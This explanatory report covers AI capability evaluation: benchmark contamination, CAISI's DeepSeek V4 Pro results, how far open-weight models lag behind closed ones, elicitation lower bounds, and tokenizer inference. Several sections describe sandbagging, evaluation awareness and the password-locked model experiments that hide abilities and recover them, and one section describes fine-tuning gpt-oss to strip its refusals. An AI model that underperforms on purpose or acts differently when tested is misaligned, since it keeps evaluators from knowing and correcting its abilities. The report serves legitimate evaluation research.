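One method is to show the model the beginning of a question and see whether it can write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B this way. One question in MATH-500 asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question correctly, worked through it and gave the right answer, 7. Llama continued with a different question, about divisors.

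The researchers cut each question off after 80%, 60% or 40% of its length and had the models write the most likely continuation. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 80% shown | 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
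| AMC | 83 | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Alibaba and Meta released these models before AIME 2025 took place, so the models can't have memorised its questions. Yet when shown the first 80% of each question, Qwen completed 5 of the 30 exactly and Llama completed 3. These matches are false positives, which can occur because many contest problems end with a short stock phrase that a model can guess, such as a request for m + n. When shown only 60%, neither model completed any AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench question, so an exact match at 60% is much better evidence of memorisation. By that standard, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the wording of about half of MATH-500.

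The researchers also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. With 60% of each question shown, Qwen got 53.6% of the MATH-500 answers right and Llama got 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen got 2.0% right and Llama got 1.0%. Luck can produce false positives here too, because many answers are short numbers. For example, Llama got one AIME 2025 answer right through faulty reasoning.

A model with a low completion rate may still have learned a solution from a page that worded the question differently. When the rate is high, researchers can't tell from it how many points the model gained from memorisation, since it might have solved some of the memorised questions anyway.

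To test Qwen on questions it couldn't have memorised, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, such as sums of fractions and squares. With the chat template, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell gradually as the expressions got longer, as one would expect if the models were really calculating. But long arithmetic is too different from MATH-500 for a comparison of the two scores to show how much the MATH-500 score is inflated.

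The researchers then used these expressions to test why random rewards had improved Qwen's MATH-500 score. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones. The answers often had many decimal places, so a model would almost never have earned an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers gave partial credit instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

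where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns about 0.8. Accurate rewards steadily improved the model. Random ones led to unstable training and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

The study provides strong evidence that Qwen had memorised the MATH-500 questions, but Mao and colleagues' later results on generated problems make its conclusion that random rewards led the model to retrieve memorised answers less certain.

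DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the distilled model's MATH-500 score may also partly reflect memorization. The study didn't test V3-Base, the starting point for the full R1, but anyone able to run V3-Base could give it the same partial questions.

### New contests and reworded questions

A downloaded model can't have trained on a question written after its release, so researchers can use each new contest as an easy test for contamination. The test is more reliable for downloaded weights than for a hosted model, which the company may have updated since its release.

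A lower score on the new contest may only mean that it was harder. DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 on AIME 2024, while CAISI measured 58.3% on OTIS-AIME 2025. That looks like a large drop, but OTIS-AIME is a mock contest with different authors, and CAISI used its own settings. Testers can partly correct for difficulty by giving both contests to a second model:

excess drop = (old score − new score, tested model) − (old score − new score, comparison model).

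If the tested model scores 80% on the old contest and 65% on the new one, while the comparison model scores 70% and 62%, the excess drop is 7 points. The comparison works only if the second model hasn't memorised the old contest too. Chance is also a serious problem because each contest has only 30 questions. The standard error of the tested model's 15-point drop is about 11 points, so a convincing result would need several contests.

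Testers can avoid comparing two different contests by rewording the same questions, or by changing a detail so that the answer changes. If the robe in the GSM8K question took 6 bolts of blue fibre instead of 2, the answer would be 9 instead of 3. A model that still answers 3 has probably memorised the original.

An ordinary drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. The new version may be ambiguous, contain a mistake or need harder arithmetic, and models are sensitive to wording even on questions they have never seen. As a safeguard, testers can also reword some unpublished questions and see how much the score falls on those. They also have to allow for chance. Suppose a model gets 12 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right only in the original wording, and another 8 only in the new wording. Its score falls by 2 points, but the standard error of that drop is √(12 + 8) / 198, or 2.3 points.

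Rewording can also miss contamination, because a model that learned a method from a leaked solution may apply it correctly to the new version. For this reason, METR's check of V3 on reworded GPQA questions makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely but doesn't rule out other kinds of help from contamination. The check also doesn't settle the question for R1, because R1 went through a great deal of further training.

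### Held-out benchmarks

Held-out benchmarks prevent most contamination, but a low score on one can have many causes. The questions may be harder than those on public tests, require a different skill, or contain mistakes that readers can't find because the questions are private. Anyone who treats every low score as a sign of contamination will wrongly accuse many developers.

The questions can also leak, because an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers to test a closed model. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its sets of abstract puzzles "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen it. Such leaks are more likely to help closed models, which would make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

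### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 on cloud H200 and B200 processors, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum thinking. It reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score to check for errors in its set-up. For multi-step tasks, it used the same ReAct scaffold as for GLM-5.2, with a budget of 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking test, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified.

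Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. One was PortBench, the program-rewriting test that CAISI also gave GLM-5.2, and the other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The scores in the table are percentages, except in the last row.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | Software | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
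| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | No result | 63 | 79 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
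| Estimated ability | All | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

V4's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI tested V4 on only some of the 285 puzzles and used its statistical model to predict the results on the rest.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came from tests that DeepSeek's report had left out, mainly PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles. CAISI didn't find that DeepSeek had published false scores.

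CAISI also compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose because it was the only American model that performed about as well as V4 at a similar price per token. On the tasks both models solved, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI left both held-out tests out of the cost comparison for technical reasons.

### What a gap of 460 points means

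The last row of the table comes from the method that CAISI also used for GLM-5.2, in which the chance of success p is the logistic function of a model's ability θ minus a task's difficulty δ. This time CAISI fitted it to 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A little algebra turns the formula into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ).

When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points correspond to a factor of ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds of success are

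10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times as high. The ± figures are 95% ranges. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points and the ratio lies between about 11 and 18.

Odds of 14 to 1 don't mean that GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks. The formula gives these chances:

| V4's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Averaging scores also makes the odds ratio look smaller. If V4 had a 10% chance of solving half the tasks in a benchmark and a 90% chance of solving the other half, it would average 50%. GPT-5.5, with 14 times V4's odds on every task, would average about 80%. The odds ratio calculated from those averages is only 4. CAISI's PortBench scores of 44% and 78% give a similar ratio of about 4.5.

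### Other explanations for the gap

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on GPQA Diamond, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is held out. The larger gap on PortBench is not strong evidence that V4's public score is inflated, because both models score near the maximum on GPQA, which leaves little room for a gap. V4 fails about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5 on both tests (10% versus 4% of questions on GPQA, and 56% versus 22% on PortBench).

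GPT-5.4 mini also does well on GPQA and badly on PortBench, and V4 scores 3 points higher on each. If contamination had inflated V4's public scores much more than GPT-5.4 mini's, V4 should have fallen behind on the held-out test.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is less favourable to V4. V4 equals or beats Opus on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and is within a point of it on GPQA, but it trails by 16 and 17 points on the two held-out tests. The models' similar results on the public tests can't all be due to both scoring near the maximum, because both are well below it on FrontierScience. V4 seems to be relatively better at the public science and mathematics tests than at PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

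Subject matter may be one reason. V4 also trails Opus by 14 points on the hacking test, which CAISI assembled from puzzles on an Arizona State University platform and doesn't count as held-out. Kimi K2 Thinking showed a similar pattern in November 2025. In NIST's results, it beat GPT-5 on the SMT mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored only 40.0% on Cybench, a public hacking test, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore do badly on a test even when the questions are public.

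The scaffold may also account for some of the gap, since CAISI used the same one for every model on PortBench and the hacking test.

Narrow training is another possibility. A developer can train a model on thousands of competition problems and software repairs without including a single test question. The model's scores then reflect real improvement at those kinds of task but overstate its ability at other work. New questions would help to distinguish this from contamination. A narrowly trained model should do just as well on a fresh set of GPQA-style questions, while a contaminated model should do worse. CAISI's three mathematics contests can't be used to separate the two explanations because all of them took place before V4's release.

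The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI combined the tests. It weighted the five subjects equally, and the benchmarks equally within each subject. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks in the table, hacking and abstract reasoning, with one test apiece, each count for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics contest counts for a fifteenth. The three tests with the widest gaps then make up half of the total. That weighting is reasonable for an agency concerned with security, but someone who mainly wants help with mathematics would calculate a much shorter lag from the same results.

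### How far behind are open-weight models?

Even government evaluators get different lags for V4 depending on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results from two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best model for such work even when it was new. The lag for the same weights is therefore two months on DeepSeek's benchmarks, five on AISI's short tasks, more than seven on AISI's simulated attack, and eight on CAISI's suite.

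Other estimates cover open-weight models more generally. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a dated list, *Open-weight models*, which includes Barry's comparison on hacking, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), uses a combined index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The newest estimate is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks looked at public and private tests separately.

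| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average on a combined index | About 3 months |
| Spring 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Nine public tests | 4-6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Eight private tests | 8-10 months |
| May 2026 | NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average on a combined index since January 2026 | 4 months |
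| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4-7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6-7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, combined index | 93 days |
| 8 December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated networks | 4-5 months |

AISI's December report compares two models but doesn't give a lag in months, so the table shows the time between their releases. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also fits this range, with a lag of about six months overall and four on hacking.

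### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from when the lag is measured. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and looks back to the first public closed model that reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. R1's lag on its release day was 130 days, or a little over four months. The release-day lag of its successor, V4, depends on the test, as described above. An estimate made on release day will usually be shorter than an average over several months.

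Small errors in a score can also produce large errors in the lag, because the best closed score rises in steps. In an April 2026 example from Epoch AI's data, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, just below the eight-month-old GPT-5. Kimi K2.6, released two weeks later, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro. The two open-weight models were only 1.7 points apart, and the uncertainty range for each was about ten points wide. The estimated lag for a single model can therefore easily be wrong by several months.

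The analysis of 17 benchmarks reduces this problem by using about 110 comparisons. It set score levels on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight one reached each level. The lag on private tests was nearly twice as long as on public ones. This is the broadest evidence that public scores overstate open-weight models' abilities, but the two groups of tests differ in more than secrecy. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, which had the longest lag, were private.

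Private tests may also be biased against open-weight models. Evaluators who want to keep their questions away from Chinese developers often run the models through an independent hosting company, and a faulty host lowers the score. Developers of closed models may also have had access to the questions on some private tests. Both problems would make open-weight models appear further behind on private tests, even if those models were not contaminated.

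GLM-5.2 also lagged further behind closed models on a longer task. On AISI's short hacking tasks, which test one skill at a time, it matched closed models that were four months older. On a simulated network that requires a chain of 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. It also thinks its results slightly understate the open-weight models' abilities, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Even so, AISI found a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

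Models only a few months apart can also differ greatly in what they can do. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its hacking ability by having it build attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In AISI's simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

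The joint report gives no lag for K3, and its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based only on the V8 test. The evaluators switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so the gap in what the public can use for an attack may be smaller.

Estimates also depend on which open-weight models are included. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average.

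The evidence suggests that the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026 trailed closed models by about three months on a broad index and four to five months on long hacking tasks. AISI's new test networks have stronger defences than its earlier ones. On three of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026, though neither model completed the hardest network. All these figures compare public releases, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

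## Does a low score show that a model cannot do the task?

A low score shows that a model failed with the prompts, tools and settings its testers gave it. Another team may get a higher score from the same model with a better scaffold or some extra training, so evaluators treat a score as a lower bound on ability. This uncertainty matters more with an open-weight model because anyone can keep improving it after its release, which can't be undone.

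### What a lower bound means

Suppose testers try three scaffolds on the same set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 10%, 25% and 40% of them. The model can evidently solve 40%, and the two lower figures mostly reflect bad scaffolds. A fourth scaffold that nobody tried might have reached 60%. If S(e) is the model's success rate with elicitation method e, then

highest S(e) among the methods tried ≤ highest S(e) among all possible methods.

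Nobody can measure the most a model can do, but a sound score sets a lower limit on it. That score can change with very little work. For example, CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5-10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai supplies. Luck or contamination can make a score unsound by pushing it above the model's real success rate.

A prompt can give a model so much help that success is weak evidence of the model's own ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give the example of translating single words from French to English. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable prompt, so a model that then translates well already had the ability, whereas pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt supplies it. They call an ability "hidden" from a tester if some reasonable prompt would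 bring it out but the tester doesn't know which one.

### Why the bound matters more for open weights

A company that underestimates what a closed model can do can restrict or withdraw it later, but copies of an open-weight model stay in use. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

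According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users can also fine-tune released weights to improve performance on a harmful task or to undo the safety training. Many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do this, but a group that has both can share the modified model.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) build their advice to developers around that possibility. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. It sorts users into four levels, from ordinary people who run a model unchanged to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users then only have to download. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced group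 could get out of the weights, and treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards affects the dangerous abilities of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

Elicitation methods also improve after a model is released. Researchers can run a new scaffold on the same weights, so a score that was close to the model's real limit on release day can later be too low.

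### How hard did METR try?

While evaluating R1, for example, METR spent less than a week in March 2025 working on the scaffold, which noticeably improved R1's results on the practice tasks. METR noted that nobody can prove an elicitation method is the best possible. It did even less elicitation for the AI research problems because it had no separate practice set for tuning the scaffold.

For the June 2025 tests, METR spent about one workday on each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It had also given several of the American models different scaffolds that it found worked better for them. The comparison between R1 and OpenAI's o1 or o3 therefore partly reflects how much work METR put into each model. R1 is probably somewhat more capable than its time horizon suggests, though one of METR's choices may have helped it. In March, METR dropped runs that ended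 in server errors, and R1's own careless commands may have caused some of those errors.

METR plotted each model's time horizon against the number of tokens used and concluded that only Qwen2.5-72B was likely to benefit substantially from a bigger token budget. More tokens in the same scaffold would probably not have helped R1 much. The plot doesn't show whether a different scaffold, or training in command-line work, would have helped.

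A low score can still be good evidence of inability if the model fails at something much easier than the task that matters. METR designed all its tasks to be easier than carrying out a real cybercrime or automating AI research, and many are tidier than their real equivalents. A model that passed them all might still be harmless, but METR considers failure a good sign that a model lacks dangerous autonomous abilities. R1 failed most of the longer tasks, so even with a modest improvement from better elicitation, it would have been far from carrying out a cybercrime or automating AI research unaided.

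### Could a model underperform on purpose?

METR's estimates assume that the model was trying. Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse than it can, and METR stated in both reports that its tests were not robust to this. It made no attempt to check whether R1 was sandbagging, and did not claim that it was.

A developer could train a model to hide an ability from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions from regulators. Greenblatt and colleagues, who make this comparison, also suggest that a capable model with aims of its own might behave harmlessly because it recognised that it was being tested.

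Models may already be able to recognise when they are being tested. An earlier study found that the internal activations of one model with 70 billion parameters differed between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same ability in 15 open-weight models and reports that it scales predictably with model size. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, but it may still do its best.

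Better prompts may not raise the score of a model that is deliberately underperforming, but fine-tuning might, because it changes the weights directly to make correct answers more likely.

### The password experiments

Researchers can't easily tell whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, because they rarely know what a model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities themselves. Their method had four steps:

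1. Take a capable model and collect good answers to a set of problems.
2. Collect poor answers to similar problems from a much weaker model.
3. Train the capable model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weak model when it doesn't.
4. Fine-tune this "password-locked" model without using the password, and measure how much of its performance comes back.

The score with the password shows how well the model can really do, so the researchers knew exactly how much an elicitation method had missed. They used four main tasks:

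| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder, 7B | Pythia, 1B |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | Pythia, 1B |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder, 7B | Pythia, 1B |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral, 7B | Pythia, 7B |

On the three tasks that need long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a long one. On code and mathematics, the fine-tuned models nearly matched the scores they got with the password. On explaining faults, they improved quickly but stayed well below those scores, probably because they couldn't imitate the reference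 explanations closely.

One example can't teach a model to program, so a large jump in score after so little training shows that the model already had the ability and that the original low score was misleading. If the score doesn't jump, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the examples may have been poor or the training badly chosen.

When the researchers instead fine-tuned the locked models on poor examples, using answers from the weaker model Llama-7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their real ability, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation that had fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

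Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and it usually worked across subjects in MMLU, even when each subject had its own password. A tester who can write good examples for only part of a field may therefore uncover abilities in the rest of it. Fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective at restoring performance in the locked ones.

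The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where a tester can recognise a right answer but can't write one. One version ran for 50 rounds, and in each the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two code tasks, provided the weak model being imitated was good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from because the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, which it was imitating, was so bad. When the locked model imitated random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

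These results don't settle the most important case, in which a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert. Nobody could then write good examples for it, and reinforcement learning is less dependable.

Real hidden abilities may also be harder to find than these were. Greenblatt and colleagues had added the lock to finished models with a short round of training, and such changes can be superficial. To see whether this had made the lock easier to remove, they trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, with the lock from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples but still worked. The researchers didn't test models that a developer had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning.

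### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have mostly asked the broader question of what someone with the weights could make the model do, whether the ability was hidden or new. Distinguishing hidden abilities from new ones matters for understanding the model, but someone who wants to misuse it can benefit from either.

Casper and colleagues call unrealised ability of this kind a "capability overhang". They cite work in which fine-tuning a model on a few examples and having it reason for longer raised its performance well above the advertised level. Two groups released toolkits in 2025 for testing models after various modifications, but Casper and colleagues think neither covers enough of what users could do. Results also depend heavily on the training settings and data, so another attempt may break a safeguard or raise a low score even if the first did not.

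### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if other people modified it. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such tests before release. Developers had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which describes only the unmodified version.

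In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained gpt-oss further to stop it refusing and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The released version had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the human experts. The retrained version still scored below the experts on another biology test, which involved finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

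Overall, the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained model roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models of the time in biology. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models without substantially advancing them, which contributed to its decision to release the weights.

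OpenAI compared its retrained gpt-oss model with R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as their developers had released them. The same training would probably have improved those models too, so the study is likely to overstate gpt-oss's lead. This makes OpenAI's conclusion about added risk more cautious, but the study did not measure how dangerous R1 could become with the same training.

OpenAI had a stake in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the study exactly. Wallace and colleagues used the company's internal training software. They described the method only in outline and withheld the retrained weights to avoid helping anyone misuse the model. An outside group with enough money could still run its own version on the public weights.

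Strictly, tests of this kind raise the lower bound on what others could extract, though Tse and colleagues describe them as tightening the upper bound. OpenAI's result shows what one expert team achieved with mid-2025 methods, and a later team might do better.

### RAND's review of 37 model families

Most developers test much less thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published in May 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed how developers and others had evaluated open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that evaluators mostly use practices designed for closed models, which overlook the distinct risks of publishing the weights. They propose four requirements for "proportional evaluation". Of the 37 model families they reviewed, one met all four and most met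 none.

The finding agrees with Casper and colleagues' complaint that technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests on modified versions. Casper helped write both publications, so they are not fully independent. A model family that fails the requirements isn't necessarily dangerous. For most of these models, there is less evidence about what the weights could do after release than a reader of the published scores might assume.

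At least one developer has since changed the order of its release steps. According to the framework that Z.ai helped write, the company first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights in August 2026 only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order at least gives the developer a chance to act on a bad result while it still controls the model.

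### How much elicitation is enough?

If a low score can always be blamed on weak elicitation, it seems that no evaluation could reassure anyone, because a critic could always demand another month of work. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. This balance matters legally in Europe, where since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them.

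Testers can answer much of the objection by stating their effort and budget. No one can know the highest success rate that an unlimited budget would make possible, but testers can estimate the highest rate that anyone could reach on a particular budget, and others can check the estimate by spending the same amount. Testers can then replace "this model can't do the task" with a narrower claim that others could prove wrong, such as "a team of three specialists couldn't get it to do the task in two weeks with $50,000 of computing".

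Stated budgets also make comparisons fairer. If METR had spent a week on every model in its June tests, the differences between R1 and the American models would have been easier to interpret. A scaffold may still suit one model better than another, but equal effort removes one source of bias.

Testers don't yet report their budgets in the same units. Casper and colleagues note that studies of modified models variously count tokens, training steps, computing power or human effort. Thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that withstands them may be weaker than it sounds. Money and skilled working time are more useful measures, because a reader can compare them with what a criminal group or a government could spend. A budget also needs a date, since the same work usually gets cheaper over time.

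A testing budget large enough to rank models may be far too small for deciding whether to publish weights. METR spent one workday on each of DeepSeek's models, which was enough to place them roughly among the models of late 2024. A developer couldn't learn from that what a well-funded group could do with the weights and a year. For that decision, the tester's budget has to be close to that of the most capable likely misuser, as OpenAI's was meant to be, or the model has to fail by such a wide margin that a larger budget would be unlikely to matter.

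Testers can learn more from any budget by reporting how the score changed as they spent it. If a model solves 20% of tasks after one day of elicitation, 31% after three and 32% after ten, more work of the same kind probably won't add much. If it solves 20%, 35% and 50% at those same points, the testers stopped too early. A flat curve, like METR's token plot for R1, is evidence only about the methods the testers tried.

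## What can the released files reveal about undisclosed training?

A developer's published tokenizer and weights are products of its private training data. Researchers have used these files to estimate how much of a tokenizer's training text was code, identify models built from another company's weights, and extract almost all of a novel. Each result is an inference, and some are much more reliable than others.

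### Languages and code in the tokenizer's data

A developer trains the tokenizer on text before training the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. With English text, it might join "t" and "h" early on, and later "th" and "e". The tokenizer's files usually list these merges in order, so they rank the pairs by how common they were in the training text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Mixture Inference* that GPT-4o's tokenizer joined a semicolon and a line break in its 52nd merge, which suggests that its training text included a lot of code.

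They used this ranking to estimate the proportions of different languages. Suppose a tokenizer's training text was a mixture of English and French, and that samples of each language have these (invented) counts per thousand pairs:

| Pair | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 2 |
| e + s | 12 | 30 |
| i + n | 22 | 10 |

Let x be the English share. If the first merge was "th", that pair must have been at least as common as "es" in the mixture:

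30x + 2(1 − x) ≥ 12x + 30(1 − x),

so x is at least 61%. If the second merge was "es", it must have been at least as common as "in":

12x + 30(1 − x) ≥ 22x + 10(1 − x),

so x is at most 67%. Two merges have narrowed the English share to between 61% and 67%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and the researchers recount the pairs after each one. Their sample text never quite matches the developer's, so some of the inequalities conflict. They therefore use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the proportions that violate the inequalities least.

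Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. It rose to 1.7 points when they took their samples from Wikipedia although the tokenizers had learned from general web pages. They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated training text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English |
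| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% non-English |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% non-English |
| Mistral Nemo | 46.6% non-English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code |
| Gemma | 28.4% non-English |

The estimates for different kinds of English are less convincing. Meta reported that 4.5% of the original Llama's training data was books and 67% came from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. The method gives 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer and the model on different text. But they also estimated that books made up 7-26% of the training data for every tokenizer they studied, including GPT-2's, whose dataset didn't explicitly include books. A systematic error in the method could produce the same pattern.

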